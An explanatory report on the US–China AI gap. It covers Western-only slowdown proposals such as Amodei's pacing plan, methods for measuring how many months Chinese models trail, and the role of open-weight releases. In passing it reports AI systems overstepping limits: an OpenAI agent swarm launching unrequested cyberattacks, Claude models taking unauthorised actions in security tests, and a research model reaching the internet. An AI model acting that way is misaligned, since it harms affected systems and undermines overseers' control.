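# The United States–China AI gap and what a slowdown confined to Western labs would concede

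## What would a slowdown confined to Western labs be?

American companies build the most capable AI systems in the world, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. During 2026 the heads of the leading American companies came to believe that capabilities were improving too fast for safety work to keep up, and they asked for a slower pace. Most of their proposals would create a one-sided slowdown, binding companies in the United States and other democracies but not those in China. The standard objection is that this would give up the American lead without improving safety, because somebody less careful would build the same systems a little later.

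The main American developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. "Western" mostly means American here. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a model at the frontier in March can be well behind it by December. Making one takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds a huge body of text and other data through the chips and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts the data well. In later stages, such as reinforcement learning, the developer rewards successful attempts at tasks,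 and the model learns to write software or work through a long job on a computer by itself, as an "agent".

The leading American labs mostly keep their models' weights secret and sell access to the models. Chinese labs often release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which nobody can take back once the weights are published.

Calls for a slowdown come mainly from fear of loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and nobody can stop or correct them. Alignment is the work of giving a model the goals its developers intend. The other large worry is misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

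### Four measures under one name

People use "slowdown" for measures that differ a lot in cost and in reach.

| Measure | What stops | What carries on | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Public access to a finished model | Training, and use of the model inside the company | One company |
| Training pause | Some or all training runs | Other research at the company, and everything at its rivals | One company |
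| Coordinated pacing | Development at full speed | Training and research at a lower speed | Companies in the democracies that take part |
| Halt | All frontier development | Use of existing models | Every lab in the countries that adopt it |

A delayed release, a training pause or pacing among democracies would not bind Chinese labs, and a halt would bind them only if Beijing adopted it too. An American law, such as the ban on the most advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for, would apply only in the United States. A delayed release may not slow frontier development at all, since the company can keep using the unreleased model to help build its successor.

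### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the central proposal on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He explicitly said that training and technical progress would continue under this proposal. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he said had caused a drastic acceleration since about the summer. Some outside support for this comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training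 of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The second reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines.

The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and alone.
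2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally awkward, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so it needs government help.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Only global coordination would bind a Chinese lab, and Amodei did not treat it as a precondition for the other steps in his plan. "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" that American companies hold, he wrote, and if they slow by more than that, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Amodei and the plan's critics agree that the lead limits how much democracies can slow down on their own, but they disagree about how much slowing it allows.

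The time available for a slowdown looks short on Amodei's own figures. In the September essay, he writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. In the sequel, he writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Democracies cannot slow down by a year or two within a lead of that size unless the lead grows, Chinese progress slows along with American progress, or China agrees to slow down.

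That sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on 30 November. Amodei again rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The sequel outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a power to block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones.

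On China, the sequel calls for coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls", the US rules that limit Chinese access to advanced chips and the equipment that makes them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the rest of Amodei's answer as saying that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, agrees.

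### What American labs have done so far

The word "pacing" was in use before Amodei's essay. In July, 1,134 AI lab employees signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours (Fortune, 2026). Training was then interrupted four times.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. By 1 September Anthropic had also paused some training, after Claude models took unauthorised actions during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and they could return to their old jobs only once their teams met security criteria. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating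 its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

These three pauses were reactions to things going wrong, but no incident prompted the fourth. In Part 2, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment.

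Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months, but research continues while pretraining waits, so the delay would probably reduce the lead by far less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much the measures would slow the frontier, using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants a much longer slowdown.

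| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days to the arrival of dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout the AI-driven acceleration | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period, from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

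The distributions behind these medians are wide, and Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. Still, the estimates suggest that what Anthropic has done voluntarily reduces the US lead very little. The waiting period Amodei wants in law could use up from under a third of the lead to most of it if it bound only American labs and Chinese labs kept their present speed.

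The delay also may not have been a sacrifice. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post that quoted the passage, asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be spending the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Embedded evaluators could in principle answer that.

### The political reaction

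The leaders of the other labs backed the proposal within a day. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the September essay appeared, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed by early afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction that evening but said the details needed work. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) left open whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

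Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States led China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He allowed that guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen". He then called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called the push an American strategy of containment, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. The American and Chinese complaints fit different parts of the plan, since pacing among democracies, taken alone, would help China catch up, while chip controls would hold it back.

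On 29 September the White House and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, none of which limits speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more favorable and credited the accord with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators. Congress had passed nothing by mid-September, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought significant legislation unlikely before a major incident.

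Some critics doubted the motive for the proposal. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to have rules written in their own favour. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it asked everyone to slow down. As the leader, Anthropic had an obvious interest in a pace that kept the companies in their current order.

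The commercial interest is even clearer with chip controls. Anthropic competes for customers with Chinese labs, and the controls it supports make those labs' work harder and more expensive. The controls would also lengthen the American lead, which Amodei's plan relies on, so there is a reason to support them apart from commercial interest. That interest is a reason to check the companies' claims about China against other evidence, but it does not show that the claims are false.

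### The objection and its four claims

Sacks and others argued that slowing down lets less scrupulous adversaries catch up. If American labs gave up a year of progress while Chinese labs, 6 to 12 months behind, kept going, the Chinese labs would probably overtake them and have the best model in the world by the end of that year. Dangerous capabilities would arrive not much later than without the slowdown, but with developers who test less and whom no American regulator can reach. The United States would also lose some of its protection because, as Amodei himself says, carefully built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that is built carelessly or used maliciously. And it would have less to offer Beijing in negotiations over a joint slowdown.

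This argument rests on four claims, and each could turn out to be wrong:

- The gap is small. If it were several years, American labs could slow down a good deal and still be ahead.
- China would not slow down. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American work, or if Beijing has its own reasons for caution, a slower American frontier might mean a slower Chinese one.
- China is less careful. If Chinese labs took equal precautions, their catching up would change who holds the technology without making an accident at the frontier more likely.
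- Being first matters. If a lead of a few months brings no lasting military or economic advantage, there is less reason to run risks to protect it.

If the gap is small and China is undeterred, China would take the lead. The argument that this would be a disaster also depends on either China being careless, which affects the risk of losing control, or a large advantage to being first, which would make even a careful Chinese lead harmful to the United States and its allies. All four conditions are matters of degree, and so is the slowdown. A three-week delay is acceptable on almost any view of China, but very few views would support a unilateral halt of three years.

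## How many months do Chinese models trail American ones?

In early December 2026, the best Chinese models were probably 6 to 10 months behind the best released American ones in general capability, up from about 5 months in July. Those who object to a one-sided slowdown start from the claim that this gap is small. Published figures range from a few weeks to more than a year, and headlines in 2026 reported both near parity and a widening gap. Most of the disagreement comes from what people measured and how they converted it into months.

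### Turning a score into months

To estimate the lag in months, analysts score many models, plot the scores against release dates, and measure the horizontal distance between the American and Chinese lines. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is the time since the American frontier was where the best Chinese model is now. The forward-looking lag is the time China will need to reach the current American frontier. People usually use "lag" to mean the backward-looking one because it needs only past data, while the forward-looking one is a forecast.

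If both countries improved along parallel straight lines, the backward-looking and forward-looking lags would be equal. They differ when the leader jumps ahead. If an American lab released a far better model tomorrow, the backward-looking lag would not change, because the best Chinese model would still match the same older American model. But China would have further to go, so the forward-looking lag would grow at once.

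The lag is also hard to measure because labs release models only every few weeks or months, and a Chinese model almost never gets exactly the same score as an American one. An analyst can estimate a range by counting from the release of the American model that scored just above the Chinese one, which gives a shorter lag, and the one that scored just below, which gives a longer lag. Or they can fit a trend line to each country's best models and compare the lines. Trend lines smooth out lucky releases, but they also hide changes of pace. scaling01 prefers them but concedes that they could be unfair to a Chinese model that really has broken the trend.

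The lag also depends on the day it is measured. It is lowest when a Chinese lab releases the country's best model yet, then grows by a day every day until the next such release.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Once the leading models all score near 100% on a test, it can't tell them apart, and models from 2023 would have scored zero on a test hard enough for today's. To avoid this problem, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts results from many tests, or benchmarks, on one scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, maintains the index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which borrows from item response theory, the theory examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

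Each model has one capability score, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4:

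| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability well, but only when their ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty, while a shallow one separates them less sharply over a wider range of ability.

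Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the observed scores, so a benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. The fit uses no information about release date, developer or compute. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. A single number also loses detail, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very good in its own field.

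### The record since 2023

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The 14-month gap probably dates from the GPT-4 period. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI reports that no later model has led for much more than three months. DeepSeek-V2, the first Chinese model to come close to GPT-4's score, was released in May 2024, almost 14 months after GPT-4.

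Epoch AI's published scores, with data as of 1 September 2026, extend the comparison. For some of the Chinese models that set a national record, the table counts the months back to the frontier models that scored just above and just below them.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Nearest American frontier models | Lag at release, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 and o1-mini | 1.1 to 4.3 |
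| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7 to 7.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 and o3-pro | 5.7 to 7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | 5.2 to 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.4 to 5.3 |

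These lags are measured on the day a Chinese model set a new record, when they are shortest. DeepSeek-R1's range is wide because a single release had just raised the American frontier by six points. Over the first seven months of 2026 the lag shrank by only a month or two, and the July lag is no shorter than Qwen3 Thinking's a year earlier.

### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released that month. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about 8 months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek estimated the gap at 3 to 6 months. By CAISI's reading, the results DeepSeek chose to publish put V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

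CAISI's method resembles the ECI but is simpler. It gives every task a difficulty and every model a capability, uses no slopes, and weights five domains equally: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 came out at 800 points and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, at 1,260. Since every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as good. The gap varied enormously by test:

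| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, non-public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
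| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 is close to the American models on the well-known public tests in the upper rows, and sometimes ahead of Opus 4.6, but it falls far behind on the others. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* suggested that DeepSeek tuned V4 to public benchmarks and that the model is weaker on tasks it has not seen. The commenter's other, less charitable reading is that a US agency found American models best on tests only that agency can run.

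CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a badly configured model. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles belong to a private foundation, so the government did not write all the tests on which V4 did badly. PortBench is harder to defend because CAISI had published no detailed description of it.

Epoch AI's index, which the government does not run, is the best check on CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro trails by 8 months. Epoch's September data give V4 Pro 149.2 points, just under GPT-5's 150.0, and GPT-5 was eight and a half months old when V4 appeared. The two methods therefore agree closely on V4, which greatly weakens the objection that outsiders can't check CAISI's test. But Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 in April, scored higher, at 151.0, with a lag of 5.0 to 6.4 months. CAISI's 8 months is a good estimate for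 V4 Pro but probably two or three months too long for China as a whole.

### Why "2.7%" says little

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 seemed to show something quite different. According to Caixin Global (2026), it found that the gap had "largely closed", to 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464.

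Arena ratings work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two players matters. The expected share of wins for the higher-rated model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.556

so voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a modest lead, and a fair description of how similar the two models' answers seem to people who use them.

The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464, and it depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce the gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4%, without changing any model's chance of winning. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, which makes the fall look dramatic. The two aren't comparable, because the 2023 figures are differences between scores out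 of 100.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at "around 3 percent", again the lowest on record. Even a well-defined percentage gap tends to shrink as both sides approach the top of a test, even if the follower is still as many months behind. Converting the gap to months requires knowing when American models passed the Chinese score.

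### Kimi K3, measured four ways

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than any earlier open-weight model. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

The lag looks very short on the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), where K3 came third behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When K3 was released, Fable 5, which ranks just above it, was 37 days old, and Opus 4.8, just below it, was 49 days old. From these ages, scaling01 estimates a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. GPT-5.6 Sol was only a week old, but this doesn't change the estimate, because Fable 5 had already passed K3's level a month before.

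On the ECI, the American models that score closest to K3 are much older. K3 falls between GPT-5.3 Codex, released 161 days earlier, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released 133 days earlier, so the lag is 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 used a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3. Epoch AI's later score of 157.3 is about halfway between the same two models' scores, which gives a lag of 4.9 months. The 90% interval around that later score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to lags of 7.3 to 3.8 months if the American scores are held fixed. A reported change of a few weeks in the gap is therefore well within the margin of error.

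The forward-looking estimate starts from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April for a cybersecurity programme. The model had no published ECI score, so scaling01 converted its score on Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161 (range 158 to 166). The trend line for all Chinese models reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the launch. The separate lines for Moonshot and Zhipu reach it in late December 2026, after 8.6 and 8.8 months.

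| Measure | Nearest models | Trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, looking back | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI, looking back | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |
| ECI, looking forward to Mythos Preview | no match yet | 8.6 to 11 months |

The two indexes disagree because K3 is uneven. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which are among K3's strengths, made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The Decoder reports that K3 also took first place in a ranking of website code judged by human voters, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 got about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%. The ECI counts both kinds of result. A company that wants websites could reasonably treat K3 as a frontier model, but the argument about slowing down is mostly about general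 capability and dangerous skills.

K3 was far behind on one of those skills, hacking. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main experiments. In the first, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control, meaning they could run any code they liked, in an average of 20 cases, while K3 did so in none. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5, although K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

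The forward-looking lag is longer because it is measured from Mythos Preview's release in April. K3 came out 3.3 months later and was still 5.5 points behind on the scores scaling01 used. At Moonshot's pace of about 14 points a year, closing that gap would take nearly five more months, for a total of just over eight. The 11-month figure is based on the slower trend for China as a whole.

From the trend lines, scaling01 also forecast that China would overtake the United States in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

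### The gap in December 2026

K3 was still the best Chinese model on the ECI in Epoch AI's September data, with 157.3 points, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 156.4 and an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 155.2. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, 16.7 points more than K3.

This is a large difference. By the ECI formula, on a test where K3 would get 50%, Fable 5.2 would get 79% if the test's slope were as shallow as WeirdML's and 97% if it were as steep as ARC-AGI's. When Epoch AI launched the index, a model that scored five points higher could complete tasks roughly twice as long. If that still held, Fable 5.2 could handle tasks about ten times as long as K3 could. But the index does not directly measure usefulness at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for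 an employee on the group's own tasks.

American models were at K3's level in February or March 2026, 8 to 9 months before Fable 5.2 came out. Dividing the 16.7-point gap by the American frontier's long-run trend, about 14 points a year since September 2024, overstates the lag at 1.2 years, or 14 months.

Dividing the gap by the usual 14 points a year overstates the lag because the frontier had been moving faster than that, so each point represents less time. The frontier gained 11.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, or about 27 points a year. The long-run trend pointed to about 168 for mid-November, and Fable 5.2 was six points above it. At 14 points a year, those six points equal five months, which accounts for nearly all of the error.

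The number of months that a given point gap represents has changed before. Models that did not use step-by-step reasoning improved by about 6 points a year, and at that rate a 7-point gap represented 14 months. At 14 points a year, the same gap represents 6 months. Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models has a similar mismatch between points and months. It reports an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of 4 months, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would be about 7 months.

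By 5 December, 9 to 10 months had passed since the frontier overtook K3's level. That is the lag if no Chinese model has beaten K3 since July, so it is best treated as an upper limit. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*, reports that DeepSeek's September model narrowly beat K3 on one test of coding and agent work. If Chinese labs had kept improving by 14 to 16 points a year after K3, their best model would now score about 163, roughly what Fable 5 scored in June, and the lag would be just under six months.

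Recent results suggest that the true gap is nearer the ceiling. By 8 December no Chinese model was in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The best, MiniMax-M4, had 47 points to Fable 5.2's 65. In a little over a month, the top American score had risen by seven points and the top Chinese score by one, widening the gap from 12 points to 18. The article also compares this with a gap of only four points in January, but that comparison is weaker because Artificial Analysis has since changed the index to give non-public questions 60% of the weight.

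Dividing the gap by a rate of improvement is a legitimate way to estimate the forward-looking lag if the rate is the follower's. Moonshot was improving by 13.8 points a year and Zhipu by 16.2. At those rates, a Chinese lab starting from K3's score would reach 174 between late July and early October 2027, 8.5 to 11 months after Fable 5.2's release. *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reports a bolder forecast from Zhipu's founder, who told Elon Musk in June that China would match Anthropic's top model, then Fable 5, before the end of 2026. A month later, K3 came within about five points of Fable 5.

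### Which way the estimates err

The published lags are probably too short, perhaps by a month or so, because they compare release dates and American labs may hold models longer before release. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before its launch. In July scaling01 suspected that American labs were holding back their strongest models because the legal position was uncertain. This had some basis, as Fortune reports that the US government temporarily put export controls on Mythos and Fable and at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. Fable 5.2's score in November fits the suspicion, although it could equally reflect fast progress after July. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, so only a difference in how long the two sides hold them would bias the lags.

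Safety testing is one likely source of such a difference. scaling01 thinks American labs test much more thoroughly and that this could add another month to the real gap. That month is a guess, and it overlaps with the delay for unreleased models, since labs spend part of that delay on testing. Adding the two would count some weeks twice.

Tuning to public tests can also make the gap look smaller than it is. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers, and V4's results on public and non-public tests fit that pattern. Training on a stronger model's outputs may also raise Chinese scores. The choice of benchmarks adds to the problem. Of Moonshot's 35, 24 covered vision or agent tasks, and none covered cyber, biology, chemistry or very long documents. American developers pick flattering tests too, so Epoch AI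 also runs its own and takes scores from independent leaderboards.

Some errors make China look further behind than it is. The ECI scores a model only once it has at least four usable benchmark results, so a new Chinese release can be missing from the index while the lag appears to keep growing. Non-public tests guard well against tuning, but outsiders can't check them, and the people who run them are mostly American. An evaluator could unintentionally bias the result, for instance by looking for a bug when a familiar model fails but accepting the failure when a foreign one does. The Hacker News commenter would not be surprised if a Chinese-led evaluation reached the opposite conclusion to CAISI's. For V4 Pro at least, an error that large is unlikely because CAISI and the ECI agree.

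## How do open-weight releases and distillation narrow the gap?

Chinese labs have stayed within a year of the American frontier while training on far less compute, partly because they publish the weights of many of their models, so other Chinese labs can soon build on each advance. They also use distillation, training their models on the outputs of closed American ones. Distillation matters more to the argument about a slowdown because it works best when American labs keep releasing better models.

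### What an open-weight release contains

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, points out that "open" covers a range of releases. A fully open-source release includes the training data and code as well as the weights, while an open-weight release includes only the weights. Most models that people call open are open-weight. The developer typically uploads the weights to a public site such as Hugging Face, along with enough code to run the model, a licence, and often a technical report on how the lab built it.

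Developers who download a model's weights skip pretraining, which would otherwise take thousands of chips. They can fine-tune the model by training it a little further on their own examples, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. By the end of 2025, Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fine-tuned a Qwen model into a small video captioner that became the site's most downloaded model of late 2025. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller models based on Qwen and Meta's Llama, and said that a 32-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's o1-mini.

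A model's weights don't show how to make the next model. Somebody who downloads Kimi K3 gets its abilities but not Moonshot's data or training pipeline, and going much beyond K3 still takes a lot of chips. At one byte per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 2.8 terabytes, so running it requires the means to rent a couple of servers full of AI chips.

The best American models are closed, so Chinese labs can't get their weights through open releases. Open weights mainly spread progress among Chinese labs, and from there to everyone else, including Americans. Luong quotes a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who guessed that 80% of US start-ups build on Chinese base models. That seems high, but larger companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb, for example, runs customer-service chatbots on Qwen.

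### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

Government policy is part of the answer. Beijing wants AI used throughout the economy without the country relying on foreign software. Open models help because a factory or hospital can adapt one without paying for a licence. National plans have favoured open-source development since 2017, and several local governments fund it.

The labs have their own reasons for releasing open weights. Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software, so a lab loses less revenue by giving a model away than an American lab would. A popular free model also gets a young company noticed by engineers and investors, which is how Moonshot and MiniMax became known. A lab short of chips can let other people run its model on their own chips. By Luong's count, the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American total rose from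 213 to 622.

Luong leaves open whether China prefers openness or adopted it because of a chip shortage. If the shortage is the reason, labs will probably publish less as they get richer or closer to the lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for a much larger American lead, says that Chinese labs already seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. Alibaba, for example, sells access to Qwen3-Max but has not published its weights, though Moonshot announced K3 as an open-weight model two months after the paper appeared.

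### Why nobody can take a release back

A company that runs a closed model can ban a user, quickly fix a weak safeguard for every user, or shut the model down if it turns out to be dangerous. It can't do any of this once a model's weights are on other people's machines. As Anthropic points out, users can also remove the model's safeguards, so training it to refuse dangerous requests protects against casual misuse at best.

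A slowdown therefore can't reduce the capability that is already public. A pause or a ban stops future training runs, but K3 would stay available to anyone with a copy. Governments could forbid cloud companies from hosting it, which would deter many ordinary users but would not affect private copies or servers in other countries.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3 months since January 2023. It put the average for January to May 2026 at 4 months. This is weak evidence that the gap grew, because the first figure covers nearly three years and the second only five months.

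The 4-month estimate also depends on a lenient test. For each day, Epoch AI finds the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than the best open model available. It tests significance by refitting its capability index many times on resampled benchmark results. An open model has "caught up" if it beats the older frontier model in at least 5% of the refits. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag is 6 months.

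These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all published open-weight models, and some of Alibaba's best models are closed. Between 2023 and 2025, open models trailed by 3 months on average and Chinese models by 7. One reason for the difference is that Western companies made some of the best open models of that period, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024.

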